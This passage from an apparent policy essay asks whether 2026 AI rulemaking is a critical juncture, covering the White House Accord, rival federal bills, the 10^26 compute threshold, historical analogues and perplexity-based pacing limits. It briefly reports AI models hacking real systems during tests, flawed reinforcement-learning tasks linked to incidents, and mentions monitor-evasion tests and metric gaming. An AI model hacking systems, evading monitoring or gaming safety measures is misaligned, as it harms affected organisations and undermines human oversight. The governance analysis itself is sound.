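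Toby Ord, another philosopher, replied to an earlier version of the argument that influence is unlikely to be spread evenly over history. After extinction or permanent lock-in, nobody can decide the matter again, so early generations have a better chance of being the decisive ones. How much this matters depends on the starting assumption. If a civilisation lasts a million centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance for this one is one in a million. But someone who knows only that about 3,000 centuries of human history have passed without a decisive event might use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance of such an event in the next century at about 1 in 3,000.

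Others point to what is unusual about the present. All humans still live on one planet, where a single disaster could affect everyone, and economic growth is much faster than it was for most of history. Such growth can't continue for long on a cosmic timescale, since an economy that grew by 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would become about 10<sup>86</sup> times as large. MacAskill accepted that such facts make the present unusually influential but thought a later time would probably be more influential. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022), Andreas Mogensen replied that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous and criticised both his arguments.

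The low prior is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that this is the most important century. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI has critical junctures. For this to be a critical juncture, today's leaders need an unusually large effect on a particular outcome, such as who controls the most capable models, compared with leaders in the years just before and after, rather than with everyone who will ever live. History contains many periods like that.

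### One juncture, several or none

The influence that people have over AI could be spread over time in three ways.

| Shape | When choices matter most | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| One short juncture | In the same few years for most outcomes | AI research keeps accelerating and one developer pulls far ahead |
| A series of junctures | In separate short periods for different outcomes | Control of models, military use and employment become hard to change at different times |
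| Slow accumulation to a tipping point | At no particular time | People lose influence steadily, and no single decision explains much of the loss |

The view that there will be a single juncture depends on the most assumptions. AI would have to accelerate its own development for long enough to affect many outcomes at once, despite the slow institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. METR's assessment makes this more plausible than it was a year ago, but so far rival companies have usually caught up with one another within months. Repeating the assessment at several companies would help test this view. If their pace of development were still about twice the old rate at the end of 2027, AI's effect on its own development would look weak. If it had reached four or eight times the old rate without a matching rise in computing power, the case for one short juncture would be much stronger.

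On present evidence, the decisive choices about AI seem more likely to come in a series than within one short period, because AI research, military use and ordinary employment are changing at different speeds. Genewein and colleagues also think AI may bring a series of transformative changes rather than one sudden step. To check this, researchers would need to find when each outcome became harder to reverse, using records like Sweden's estimates of the cost of changing sides of the road. A jump in difficulty soon after a particular decision would suggest a juncture, rather than the gradual accumulation that a steady rise would suggest.

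To detect slow accumulation, governments could track how much of their revenue comes from taxing wages, how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation, and whether organisations that stop using AI can still do their work. These indicators could all worsen without any unusual change in the time horizon or other measures of capability.

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes five tests for whether AI is still developing like earlier technologies. The tests are whether simple trends still predict performance, whether systems improve themselves without human oversight, whether safety measures keep harm down, whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, and whether schools, labour markets and the law adapt within years. The tests on self-improvement and limited resources are the most useful for judging whether a short juncture is coming. Predictability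 is less useful, since both an intelligence explosion and a gradual loss of control might follow a smooth curve.

Comparing countries is probably the best way to tell a tipping point from a critical juncture. Suppose Europe, China and the United States make different decisions about AI. Those decisions probably mattered little if all three are in much the same position a few years later, but probably mattered a good deal if the three end up far apart and the gap opened soon after the decisions.

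## Are the AI rules of 2026 being written at a critical juncture?

It will take years to compare the results of different countries' decisions about AI, but researchers can already study how the rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have developed. These rules include voluntary pledges as well as laws and executive orders. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. A period could be critical for these rules and still make little difference to AI itself, for instance if companies ignored them.

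### Have the usual constraints loosened?

Until the summer of 2026, supporters of a strong federal AI law faced a sceptical president and a divided Congress. Several possible permissive conditions, which loosen such constraints, then appeared within a few months.

AI models had begun breaking into real computer systems. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had done so in four incidents during tests. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* credits that incident with starting the latest push for safety. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) cites The New York Times as reporting that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months earlier. Researchers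 at OpenAI and Anthropic were also warning the public about AI's risks, and Perrigo reported in *The AI Tipping Point* (2026) that one researcher's resignation had drawn wide attention to them.

In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling organisation AP-NORC found that 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. A single poll can't show how much the summer's incidents added to public concern. But agreement among voters of both parties makes it less risky for politicians to support new rules.

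President Trump's position also changed. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). On September 29 he brought the chief executives of AI companies to the White House to sign a safety agreement. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). But later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

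Congress has moved less. Duball describes it as at an impasse and quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson's remark that advancing technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

The constraints on voluntary commitments have therefore clearly loosened, but those on a federal law have loosened only a little. The incidents were a shock, but even a large shock doesn't always lead to a critical juncture.

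### The White House Accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, stop the models from hacking other systems, bring in outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump compared the one-page document to "a constitution" and called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

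It also had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the president's AI task force. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House statement that set the dates.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
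| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline in the table without a completed audit.

The people involved disagree about what the Accord is for. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited it with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations". The Accord could become the basis for binding rules, or it could be used as a reason not to write any.

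The administration also has a confidential framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports a June 2 executive order. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. Secrecy makes a rule less likely to leave a legacy, because other lawmakers can't copy it and officials can drop it without anyone noticing.

### Rival bills in Congress

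Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a broad draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the most serious bipartisan attempt so far at comprehensive AI legislation. In July they turned the draft's section on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

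In October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The table compares it with the FRONTIER Act. It draws on the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the Act and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) for Anthropic's draft.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate developers? | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | Evaluators who certify themselves |
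| Who can stop a dangerous model? | The Commerce Secretary, for 45 days provisionally or 90 days after a full finding, with renewals | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| Can officials set standards for evaluators? | Yes | No |
| What happens to state laws on frontier AI safety? | Federal law overrides them | Federal law overrides them, and states also can't suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |

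Hashim criticizes Anthropic's draft but credits it with better provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research. After the backlash, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Anthropic's proposal and the FRONTIER Act have more in common than the argument over them suggests. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants a model blocked only if it threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk.

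Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, with a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, Reason, November 2026). Miotti (2026) also urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

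The proposals range from a one-page pledge to a ban, but that range doesn't prove that the outcome is open. The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, looks more realistic than the ban.

### International proposals

On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

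Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). He had already called for global governance of AI at a UN meeting in Geneva in July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The deadline makes the request easier to assess but gives governments no new reason to agree.

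Governments have found it easier to agree on regulating AI less. In 2026, all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed a non-binding American proposal that favours light regulation and advises against creating new regulatory agencies.

### How a stopgap number spread

If early AI rules are path dependent, pieces of them should survive in later rules even after the original reasons or authority are gone. A good piece to trace is the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations used to train a model, which laws use to identify frontier models.

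President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models above this threshold to the federal government. The threshold was meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set more detailed criteria. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had started using the threshold.

| Text | Test for covered models or developers | What happened to it |
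|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million in training costs | Vetoed |
| New York's RAISE Act, first version, June 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million in training costs | Signed, then replaced before it took effect |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
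| New York's RAISE Act, amended, March 2026 | The same as California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties for developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Not passed |

The wording is good evidence that legislators copied the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold from Biden's order, which referred to "integer or floating-point operations". The same phrase appears in an analysis of SB 1047 by the California State Assembly, in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and in the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). (The published bill garbles the exponent, but Trahan's office gives it as 10<sup>26</sup>.) The technology did not require this number, since the European Union's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> as its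 threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

New York provides the clearest evidence of increasing returns. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement three months later, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts. The replacement swapped much of the original text for language similar to California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A second state gains from matching the first because companies can then follow one set of definitions, and a third state would gain even more.

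But many of the rules around the number changed. SB 53's author had moved from the operating requirements of SB 1047 to disclosure and reporting. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. The legislators kept a definition that was easy to keep, but they still argued over how much the law should require.

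The threshold has lasted partly because fewer consequences now depend on it. In SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the heavier duties depend on how much money a developer earns or spends, and those amounts have changed from one bill to the next.

The computing threshold could matter more in future because of how officials would be allowed to change it. SB 1047 would have let a new state agency choose the threshold from 2027, and an early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026 could be matched in 2030 with about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly an eightieth of the threshold.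 If such a model turned out to be dangerous, only Congress could bring it under the law. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a warning about this problem in its findings, which state that less advanced models may one day need further legislation.

### How easily governments undo AI rules

Other AI rules have disappeared quickly. Besides revoking Biden's order, Trump repealed Biden's "diffusion framework" for AI exports (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Both came from the executive branch, so a new president could remove them without a vote in Congress. The White House Accord would be even easier to abandon, since a company can stop complying.

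Legislation can change quickly too. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start applying on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment took effect that postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The postponement is limited evidence about frontier rules, because it mainly concerns how organisations use AI in sensitive settings. It also left the AI Act in place, and the same amendment added a ban on apps that make fake nude images.

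A US federal law that preempts, or overrides, state law would probably be harder to undo. If California's law turns out to be too weak, New York can pass a stronger one. After preemption, anyone who wanted stronger rules for frontier developers would have to persuade Congress or a federal agency. Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft would rule out the agency route too, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. He fears the bill could close a policy window that is now wide open.

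A time limit would reduce this danger. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that preemption in the Great American AI Act would last three years, which would force Congress to reconsider it around the end of the decade. The summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no such limit, although the act would let officials update many of the detailed requirements.

### Is the period critical?

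The best argument for a critical juncture is that Congress could soon decide who can write AI rules in future. The incidents have made a federal law more likely, the rival texts differ on who could stop a dangerous model, and preemption could make the choice last. The history of the threshold shows that several governments can adopt even a provisional figure within three years. Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said "The window to get AI policy right is closing" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

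Sponsors of bills usually want their colleagues to hurry, so this is weak evidence about the window. The window may also reopen. If AI keeps improving at close to its recent rate, further incidents are likely, and each could give legislators another chance. Johnson's remark about obsolete proposals suggests that rules written for today's models may not work for later ones. In that case, the autumn of 2026 would be one of several periods when legislators could shape AI rules, and not necessarily the decisive one.

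The AI rulemaking of 2026 might also be part of the approach to a tipping point. If the damage from AI builds up until almost any government would pass a strict law, then whoever holds office in 2026 affects when the law passes more than whether it passes.

If self-regulation survives, historians could still call this period critical, but they would need to show that binding rules were nearly adopted. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee in September 2026. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the Act's supporters will probably have to start again. A bill pending in committee isn't enough to show that binding rules were close, but records showing that Trump had nearly agreed to sign one might be.

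The Accord and the Paris Call aren't enough to make these months critical, because the Accord is too easy to reverse and the Paris Call requires too little of the companies and countries that signed it. The case for a critical juncture will be much more convincing if Congress passes a preemption law in 2027 that officials can't easily strengthen.

### What to look for by 2030

Evidence available by 2030 could more easily rule out a critical juncture than confirm one. Suppose the fluid period lasts 18 months, from July 2026 to the end of 2027. The end of 2030 would come 36 months later, so the time term in Capoccia and Kelemen's formula would be only ln 2, about 0.69, compared with roughly 2.9 for January 1933 and the consolidation of the Nazi regime. Some results would still favour one explanation over the others.

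| What researchers observe by 2030 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Congress passed a preemption law by the end of 2027, and attempts to change its main duties failed despite new incidents | Critical juncture |
| Binding laws in several countries copied the Accord's system of auditors and board committees | Critical juncture, with the Accord as the important choice |
| No federal law passed, but records show that one nearly did and that later attempts had less support | Near miss |
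| Congress passed a law, then rewrote its main duties within two or three years | Influence without a lasting effect |
| Countries that chose differently in 2026 adopted similar strict rules after later incidents | Tipping point |

Researchers would also have to check whether the rules changed what companies did. The most useful evidence would be auditors' reports and any cases in which a developer delayed or withdrew a model because an evaluator or official objected. Researchers could also count the models that pose serious risks but fall below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, and see whether legislators lower it in response.

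## Can people recognise a critical juncture in time and steer it?

Evidence that arrives in 2030 will come too late to influence the AI rules of 2026. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they find out, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive.

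In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) describes much the same difficulty from inside the industry. For years AI looked to most policymakers like an ordinary consumer product, and even people who expected far more didn't know what form its effects would take. Many safety advocates, including Anthropic, so focused on measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and export controls on chips.

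A simple model shows when the dilemma is serious. Suppose a government can push a technology towards one of two designs, and choosing the worse one would do as much harm as choosing the better one would do good. Then:

expected gain = influence remaining × (2 × chance of choosing correctly − 1)

A government that is guessing has a 50 percent chance of choosing correctly and should expect no gain, however much influence it has. In the illustrative table, influence falls steadily from 100 percent in year 0 to zero. The chance of choosing correctly rises steadily from 50 to 100 percent over the years in the left-hand column.

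| When people learn which design is better | When influence runs out | Best time to act | Expected gain (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 10 | Year 10 | Year 5 | 25% |
| Years 8 to 12 | Year 10 | Year 9 | 2.5% |
| Years 8 to 12 | Year 12 | Year 10 | about 8% |
| Years 6 to 10 | Year 10 | Year 8 | 10% |

If knowledge arrives gradually from the start, a government can do fairly well by acting halfway through. If knowledge arrives late, it can gain almost nothing, but keeping influence for two more years triples the gain and learning two years sooner quadruples it. Collingridge had little faith in forecasting, so he recommended decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected easily.

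### Atomic energy in 1946

After the Second World War, diplomats discussing atomic weapons knew far more about the danger than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest, because two bombs had already destroyed two cities. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied their attempts at control between 1944 and 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. In 1946 there was both a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international affairs, two conditions that can make radical proposals politically possible, according to an extract in BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*.

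The American proposal began as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed putting uranium mines and the most dangerous plants under an international authority. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, this plan relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto them. On June 14, 1946, he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

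The United States and the Soviet Union mainly disagreed about who should give something up first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept inspections while the United States still had its bombs, which it promised to give up later. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained, and the plan could not work without it. The forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* says talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, was much weaker than the body Baruch had proposed.

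Truman and Stalin had most of the power. Truman had realistic alternatives, such as leaving out Baruch's demand about the veto or postponing the bomb tests held at Bikini Atoll two weeks after Baruch's speech. It is much less clear that Stalin would have accepted any plan with inspections, since he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945.

Later judgments of the plan's sincerity differ. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, calls it "an early, serious attempt" at control. Zaidi and Dafoe are more sceptical, warning in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) that support for such radical schemes "can be tenuous and cynical". If many supporters expected the other side to refuse, the outcome was less open than the speeches suggested, and it is doubtful that 1946 was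 a near miss. Almost everyone involved recognised the moment's importance, but neither government trusted the other enough to make use of it.

### Genetic engineering in 1975

Biologists in the 1970s had much weaker evidence of danger but much more control over their technology. They had just learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. These experiments included ones that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert DNA from tumour viruses.

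In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its estimated risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They also agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as the risks came to look smaller.

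A few researchers could start the pause in recombinant DNA research because only a small number of laboratories had the necessary skills. NIH could then enforce the guidelines on the researchers it funded by threatening to withdraw their grants. The realistic alternatives were to carry on without common rules or to let politicians write them. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research for several months in 1976, and Congress considered several bills but passed none.

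The organisers achieved something close to their aim, since research continued and caused no known epidemic. This is weak evidence that the pause prevented a disaster, because the experiments turned out to be safer than many people had feared. Agreement was also easier because the organisers had kept deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

Asilomar is still the best historical example of Collingridge's approach. The pause lasted only seven months, and NIH could loosen the rules when it learned more. Asilomar is a less promising model for AI companies, which already have huge revenues and powerful competitors, whereas in 1974 nobody was yet selling a medicine made with the new methods.

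### American research during the Second World War

The people who ran American wartime research had a lasting influence on where later innovation happened, although that was not their purpose. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, placed more than 2,000 contracts worth about half a billion dollars with universities and companies for work on radar, penicillin and many other technologies.

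The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced OSRD's effects in *America, Jump-Started* (2023). They used patent records to measure how much wartime invention OSRD had funded in each county and field of technology. Before the war, patenting had followed similar trends in the places and fields that would get more support and those that would get less. Afterwards, the heavily supported ones pulled ahead and stayed ahead until at least the 1970s, though OSRD closed in 1947. Employment in high-technology industries also grew more in the places it had supported.

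Bush's staff chose contractors for their ability, so they might have picked places that were about to grow anyway. The similar trends before the war make this less likely. Gross and Sampat think the effect lasted because researchers and companies benefit from being near others in the same field, a form of increasing returns. But the armed forces also bought research from many of the same places during the Cold War, so part of the legacy may come from later decisions.

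Bush could have relied more on the military's own laboratories or spread the contracts more evenly around the country. But he wanted results quickly, so he sent the largest contracts to strong institutions such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The contracts supplied useful technology during the war, as he intended, and the regional clusters were a by-product. People watching only for decisions that look historic would probably have missed this one. A comparable decision about AI might be which universities get computing power.

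### Keeping options open

MacAskill's proposals in *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) include delaying events that could force civilisation onto one path, and improving the path in case delay fails. He warns that many of the ideas may be misguided or even harmful.

To keep options open, he suggests preventing anyone from using AI to seize or entrench power. For example, armies could buy AI from several suppliers, and developers could test models for secret loyalty to one leader. He also suggests postponing large claims to resources in space and slowing an intelligence explosion. To improve the path, he suggests working on who would govern superintelligence, which values AI should have and what rights AIs should receive.

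MacAskill also recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless governments renew them. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. He thinks the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. Because AI could greatly speed up events, he suggests that a law might expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years.

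Expiry dates also endanger good rules. A rule with an 80 percent chance of renewal each time has only a 33 percent chance of surviving five renewals. Entrenching a rule early makes sense when its supporters have good reason to believe in it and expect its opponents to become stronger. A temporary rule is safer for decisions that nobody yet knows how to make well, which in MacAskill's view include the rights of AIs and the use of space.

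The two strategies can support each other. For example, a lasting rule against building military AI that obeys only one person would protect later generations' ability to choose. But a lasting rule about how to divide the galaxy would take a choice away from them, and people will disagree about which rules protect choice. MacAskill himself notes that a country with a large lead in AI could slow down without being overtaken, but that the same lead could make it powerful enough to dominate everyone else.

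### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Slowing down is difficult because each country or company has a reason to continue while its rivals wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to the companies. MacAskill is somewhat hopeful about the United States and China because neither government would want its economy to change beyond recognition within months, and because they would face the choice repeatedly and could punish cheating.

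Whether punishment is enough to deter cheating depends on how quickly cheating is discovered. Suppose each country gets 3 points a round if both go slowly and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Once the other finds out, both race from then on. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile only if another round is likely enough.

| Rounds of undetected cheating | Chance of another round needed for the agreement to hold |
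|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 10 | 93% |

These figures are based on the assumption that a cheater loses its advantage once caught. If a short lead were enough to win permanently, the threat of later punishment would not deter cheating. An agreement would therefore need inspectors who could detect cheating before the cheater's lead became unbeatable, and an intelligence explosion would leave them less time to do so.

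MacAskill also argues that a guaranteed 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of the whole pie. The expected amount of pie is the same, so the argument should persuade leaders who dislike risk or who would gain little from the last fifth. It is less likely to persuade a leader who is confident of winning.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord pointed out that people who work on a risk long before it arrives are nearsighted, since they can't see its details and may solve the wrong problem. Work on a specific danger is therefore usually more valuable shortly before the danger arrives.

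Other work is better done early. A research field's direction is easier to set before many people have invested in a different one. The benefits of improving one's own skills or recruiting others also take time to build up. Training four new researchers in 2026 will achieve little if the decisive choices come in early 2027, but a great deal if they come in 2036.

On Ord's argument, the best use of effort therefore depends on how fast AI develops. If METR's findings mean that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, people should put more effort into testing current models and drafting rules that officials could use immediately. If adoption takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, training and institution-building deserve more effort. Nobody knows which is right, so it would be unwise for everyone to focus on the same kind of work. Work that is useful on either timetable,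 such as recording how hard it has become to change a system, is especially attractive.

### Creating decision points on purpose

AI companies could decide in advance when they will have to stop and choose, rather than try to recognise a critical juncture as it happens. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed something like this on November 30, 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

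Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) dismisses the idea in *People must remain in control of the future* as a fancy way of setting no limits at all.

The measure they favour is perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had recommended a week earlier. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large collection of text:

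loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

perplexity = e^(loss)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Pachocki argues that most other training techniques make use of abilities that come from pretraining, so perplexity should follow the underlying progress. He published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors see how far the company has got.

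Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but describes three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

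| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening their models. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended goals. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

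*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming the measure. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang, a stock of improvements that companies have discovered but not yet used. If a limit holds for six months while researchers keep finding better methods, companies could apply all of them at once when it ends and return to roughly the old trend. Society would have had six more months to prepare, but would then face a larger jump. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could improve an imperfect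 standard later.

Kaplan's alternative combines the loss figures with a score for finished models, tests of whether those models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the results. The combination would be harder to game than perplexity alone, but companies would also have more to argue about when one of the measures crosses a limit.

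Anthropic has set some decision points for itself. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. It also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory. A six-week delay is a little over a third of the doubling time METR found for AI time horizons. That is enough time to run more tests, but probably not to solve a hard research problem.

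A limit is most useful if the company has to stop by default when a model reaches it, so that somebody must make the case for continuing. It adds little if the company can continue while people discuss the results. The limit also has to use a measure that stays relevant. Kaplan repeated a disclosure by another Anthropic founder, Sam McCandlish, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. The computing threshold in frontier AI laws may therefore already miss some of the models legislators meant to cover.

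### Does anyone know which way to steer?

Some critics think people can't predict the long-run effects of their actions well enough to steer a critical juncture. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two versions of this worry in *Cluelessness* (2016). In the first, unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they can be ignored when choosing between actions. In the second, harder version, there are serious reasons to expect large effects in both directions, and nobody knows how to weigh those reasons against each other.

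Slowing AI looks like one of the harder cases to judge. It could give researchers time to make AI safer, but it could also help an authoritarian government catch up and would delay new medicines. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei supports slowing down but opposes a complete stop, partly for these reasons. Even in hindsight, the better choice isn't always clear. International control of atomic energy might have prevented the arms race, or a country might have secretly built bombs while the others disarmed.

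This objection is strong against anyone who claims to know which constitution would be best for the next million years. It is weaker against measures whose good effects people can check within a decade, such as stopping models from breaking into other companies' computers. Keeping options open also requires less foresight than choosing a final outcome, though it still requires some, because a delay benefits whoever is in power during it.

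### Who is announcing the window?

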